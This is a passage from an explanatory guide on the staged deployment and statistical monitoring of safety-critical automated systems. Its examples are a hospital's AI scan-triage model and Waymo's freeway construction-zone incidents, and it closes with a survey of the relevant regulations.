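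The less detailed log therefore supports a stronger claim, even though the software behaved the same way. Salako and Muhammad demonstrate this with false alarms and missed dangers in a car's safety monitor. The log's level of detail makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know its type can underestimate the failure-free running needed to restore confidence, in one case by a factor of 1,000. If the assessor can set a lower limit only for all failures together, no amount of failure-free running is enough. They relate this to Popov's finding that a conservative assessment that ignored a car's operating modes was sometimes more optimistic than an ordinary Bayesian one that included them.

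The thousandfold gap comes from extreme lower limits of 1 in 10¹⁵. If the hospital group could justify a lower limit of 1 in a million for each kind of failure, it would need about 7,800 scans with the vague log and 9,400 with the detailed one. When the type of a past failure is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence, so the group would plan for 9,400 scans.

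## Introduce the system in stages and check the forecasts

After the silent trial, the hospital group still doesn't know how its radiologists will respond to the model's marks or how reordering will affect the queue. It can find out only by letting the model influence patients' care. Introducing the model in stages limits how many patients a mistake can affect.

### From silent running to full use

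| Stage | What the model may do | What the group can learn for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nothing | Its accuracy on live scans, and faults in the data connection |
| Advice | Display a mark, while the reading order stays as it is | How radiologists respond to correct and wrong marks |
| Limited authority | Reorder the queue at one hospital, within a time limit | How long scans really wait, and whether the fallback works |
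| Full use | Reorder every queue, day and night | How often rarer failures happen, and how staff habits change |

The silent data were compatible with a miss rate of 0.8% to 4.8% once radiologists see the marks. The advice stage starts to narrow that range, but slowly. In a year, the model catches 16 urgent findings that existing practice misses, and existing practice catches four that the model misses. Three months of advice would include about four cases where a correct mark could prevent a miss and one where a wrong mark could lead a radiologist to dismiss a finding. Reactions to false alarms show up much sooner, because the group might see 54 of them a week.

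While the model's authority is limited, existing practice serves as the fallback. The group might require someone to open every scan within an hour of its arrival, however the model has marked it. An urgent scan wrongly marked as routine would then wait at most an hour, provided staff can keep to the rule on a busy night. The group could also toss a coin each morning to decide whether to read that day's scans in the model's order or in order of arrival. Comparing the two kinds of day would show the model's real effect on waiting times, which the group could previously only simulate.

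The fallback needs its own test because it can fail. When Qin and colleagues upgraded their simulated robot arm, returning to the earlier version worked in only 79.8% of the cases where a new version's behaviour drifted after activation. A hospital can rehearse its fallback by switching the model off for a shift. In the robot arm study, the staged checks were worth a slightly lower task success rate (67.4%, against 72.9% when versions were replaced immediately), because by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe under immediate replacement and none were under staged upgrades.

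Full use extends the system to nights, weekends and every site, with enough scans for uncommon failures to appear. It also lasts long enough for habits to change. Radiologists who rarely find anything in scans marked as routine may gradually read them less carefully, and this could easily go unnoticed in a three-month stage.

### Size the first stage from the pessimistic bound

Suppose the first live stage covers 1,000 scans, about a week's work, and about ten of them show an urgent finding. If the model had missed none of the 125 urgent findings in a three-month silent trial, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 2.4%. Even at that rate, it would miss an average of 0.24 urgent findings that week, compared with 0.4 under existing practice.

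In the trial described earlier, the model missed two of the 125 urgent findings. That raises the bound on its miss rate to about 5% and the average number of misses to 0.5, slightly worse than existing practice. After a full year of silent running, with eight misses in 500 urgent findings, the bound is 2.9% and the average 0.29. The group can also start from the harm it will accept and work out how many scans to allow. If it accepts half a miss on average, it can allow 1,000 scans (10 urgent findings) at the 5% bound, or 1,700 scans (17 urgent findings) at 2.9%.

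The rare finding has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 scans. If the model missed every case, it would miss 0.1 on average during the week and five during a year of full use. A small first stage therefore limits the harm from a failure whose rate is unknown. But it provides almost no evidence about that rate, because even a model that always missed the finding would probably finish the week without a miss.

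### Let safe operation earn more exposure

Early bounds are pessimistic because they include the possibility that the safety analysis is wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which engineers calculate a 1-in-10-million chance of a mishap per mission, but are only 90% confident in the analysis. If it is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

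Nearly all of this risk comes from doubt about whether the system is good, and safe operation reduces that doubt. After 500 missions without a mishap, the chance of one on the next mission falls to about 1 in 135,000 by Bayes' rule, because a system that failed once in 100 missions would almost certainly have failed by then. If the bad system's failure rate is unknown, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 13,000.

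*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a rule for expanding a system's use, called *confidence bootstrapping*. The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. After T demands without a mishap, the rule gives a *confidence horizon*, the number of further demands the system can handle before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. This horizon is a multiple of T, written k × T.

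To find k, let u be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T demands. The chance of a mishap during the next kT is

(1 − P)(u − uᵏ⁺¹) / [P + (1 − P)u]

The method uses the value of u that makes the chance of a mishap largest. A very bad system would already have failed and a nearly perfect one is unlikely to fail soon, so the worst case lies between them. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, that u is about 0.7 and the chance of a mishap is 6%.

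This suits failures that should never happen, such as attaching one patient's result to another patient's scan. Suppose the group saw no such failures in the 12,500 scans of its silent trial and wants 95% confidence that none will follow.

| Confidence beforehand that the software never does this | k | Further scans | Time at the group's present volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 2,500 | 18 days |
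| 82% | 1 | 12,500 | 3 months |
| 92% | 5 | 62,500 | 15 months |

If the number of hospitals doubles, the group uses up its horizon twice as fast. For a fleet of vehicles that grows at a constant rate, Bishop and colleagues show that the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time already elapsed. With k = 5, five years of safe operation support another 7.2 years. Opening a second identical factory at the end of those five years would cut the 7.2 years to 5.8. The developer can then decide whether the extra production is worth the shorter horizon.

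The method also works for a small test fleet. In one example, a developer is 80% confident that its cars meet a strict accident limit and will accept a 10% chance of a mishap in each period, which gives k = 3. It runs one car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. After these 13 car-months without a mishap, the nine cars can run for another 4.3 months (39 car-months). The 10% applies to each period separately, and the chance of a mishap over all the periods could approach 20%, the developer's initial doubt.

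That initial confidence can be badly misplaced. Bishop and colleagues recall that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single mishap removes all the confidence built up. A car that just meets a limit of one mishap in 100 million miles still has about a 50% chance of a mishap within 70 million miles. Large fleets, and systems whose failures are as common as missed urgent findings, need a method that can count failures.

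### Write down a forecast that can fail

Before each stage, the group should record what it expects to happen and give a dated copy to someone outside the project. OpenAI also registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. The record should name the model's version and threshold, the hospitals, the scanners and the expected mix of scans. It should also state how the group will decide whether the model was right. Salako and Muhammad recommend setting that rule in advance and keeping it independent of the system's own score.

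The forecast of missed findings needs a range, because chance affects both the count it is based on and the next one. The model missed eight of 500 urgent findings in its silent year. Without changing, it could plausibly miss anywhere from two to 19 of the next 500, so even a doubling would not refute the forecast. Other predictions are easier to refute. If the group expects 62 alarms a week and gets 90 in the first week, something has probably changed.

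The forecast also has to predict failures that the group will be able to see. In the silent year, the radiologists caught only four of the model's eight misses, and the group learned of the others through follow-up. If the group stops the follow-up, it should expect to hear of about four misses a year. Comparing those four with a forecast of eight would make the model appear to miss half as many cases as it does.

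### Check the forecast after every case

An annual check could leave a bad model in use for months, and repeating an ordinary test every week would eventually raise a false alarm. A *sequential test* lets the group check after every case without making a false alarm inevitable. The best-known version, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, compares the forecast rate, here 1.6%, with a rate the group would not accept, here the 4% of existing practice. This example assumes that follow-up continues, so the group learns of every miss.

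1. The score starts at 1.
2. For each urgent finding the model misses, the group multiplies the score by 0.04/0.016, or 2.5.
3. For each one it catches, the group multiplies the score by 0.96/0.984, or about 0.976.
4. If the score reaches 20, the group stops and investigates.

If the forecast is right, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the group monitors it.

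| Misses so far | Stop if they came within this many urgent findings | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 69 | 7 weeks |
| 6 | 107 | 11 weeks |
| 7 | 145 | 15 weeks |
| 8 | 183 | 19 weeks |

If a new scanner raised the miss rate tenfold to 16% at the start of the stage, the test would raise an alarm after about three weeks on average. It would take seven weeks at a miss rate of 8% and about six months at 4%. An alarm is evidence that the miss rate exceeds the forecast, but the model might still be better than existing practice.

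If the same score falls to 1/20, the group can move on to the next stage, because a model that missed 4% of urgent findings would reach that score at most 5% of the time. This takes 122 urgent findings if the model misses none. A model whose true miss rate is 1.6% will usually miss a few and need about seven months.

### Decide beforehand what triggers withdrawal

Five cases a year are too few for any such test to protect patients with the rare finding. The group should therefore stop and review after a single miss of that finding, and after any failure that the assurance case had ruled out, such as a mix-up between patients. It should also stop if the conditions behind the forecast no longer hold, for example because the supplier changed the version without notice, or if scans start to exceed the one-hour limit.

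Someone on duty needs the authority to switch the model off, fully or partly, without consulting the supplier. If the group keeps a separate record for each situation, as Herd and colleagues do, it may find that the problem comes from one make of scanner and return only those scans to the old reading order. Unnecessary withdrawals also do harm. If radiologists act on the model's correct marks, they would miss about one more urgent finding in a month without them.

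### What survives a software update

After an update, the old version's count of failure-free scans, confidence horizon and running score no longer apply, but much of the other evidence does. The group still knows its mix of scans, how often existing practice misses a finding, how long scans wait and which faults have occurred before. It also has a year of recorded scans with established answers, which it can use to compare the two versions. If they disagree on only 20 of the 50,000 scans, experts can examine all 20 in a day. The comparison is a fair test only if the supplier hasn't trained the new version on those scans.

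Carrying over the old failure record requires a stronger argument. Bishop and colleagues would allow it if the developer convincingly shows that the change doesn't reduce safety. They warn that with machine learning, repeated repairs may just make the failure rate go up and down. Zhao and colleagues suggest calculating the result with and without the old evidence. If the group would approve the update only when it counts the old evidence, the decision depends on the claim of improvement, and a short silent run of the new version would be a sensible precaution.

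Radiologists' experience with the old version may also mislead them. If the new version raises fewer false alarms but misses a different kind of bleed, their habits will still be suited to the old one.

### Waymo's record and the freeway closures

Waymo has expanded its driverless taxi service gradually. It grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a wider operating area, including San Diego and Sacramento (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*). By late 2026, Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

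The average record is strong, with the 82% drop in injury crashes that Waymo reports over 271 million driverless miles to June 2026. But that comparison covers surface streets only, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate one. In 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, gives the sequence:

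- On 11 April, one car drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled planned closures.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- In June, it recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

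The repair was not enough. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways after three entered a construction closure near Burlingame. The order also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a car had tried to pass a patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

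Crash statistics are a poor way to detect this kind of failure because they omit cars that enter a work zone and leave without hitting anything. The situation is also rare. Suppose one freeway trip in 1,000 meets a closure, and the car wrongly enters one closure in 20. A first stage of 5,000 trips would include about five closures, and the car would have a 77% chance of handling them all correctly. Staged closures on a track or in simulation would have exposed the failure only if testers had thought to include the particular signs and cones that the software would misread.

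The incidents were also clustered, with 12 of the 13 in the recall report occurring on two days. Every car runs the same software, so if one mishandles a road closure, the next probably will too. The 13 incidents may therefore represent only a few independent failures, and a large fleet can repeat a mistake many times before anyone intervenes. An operator can limit this by automatically closing that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet after the first incident.

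Another rare situation led to a separate recall. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes an empty car that detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and slowed down, but still drove into it.

The November withdrawal left Waymo's cars operating on surface streets, where the evidence for them is strongest. Waymo also said it would keep testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that its corrections work. A count of freeway trips won't show that unless Waymo also records how many closures its cars met. By the failure-free bound, Waymo would need about 300 independent closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 100.

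### What the rules require

California requires permits for both testing and deploying autonomous vehicles. The state updated its rules on 28 April 2026, adding oversight and enforcement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the update the most significant change since driverless operation first became legal there in 2018.

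Many countries outside the United States apply United Nations vehicle regulations. One of these, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, requires the car to record when the system was in control and the manufacturer to monitor safety incidents in service. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, track and road tests, and reporting from cars in use.

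The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. The national authority must first approve the developer's test plan. Participants must normally give informed consent, and staff must be able to reverse or ignore the system's outputs. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. These provisions cover listed uses such as recruitment, while separate EU rules cover clinical studies of medical devices.

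After a high-risk system goes on sale, the Act requires its provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

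In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. The FDA's 2024 guidance on *predetermined change control plans* lets a maker describe future updates to an AI device, and how it will test them, when it first applies for clearance. It can then make those updates without a new application. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release, but FDA guidance is not binding. Incident reports depend on someone noticing that the device contributed to the harm. If the model marks a bleed as routine and the radiologist overlooks it too, nobody may file a report, so the hospital group has to arrange its own follow-up.
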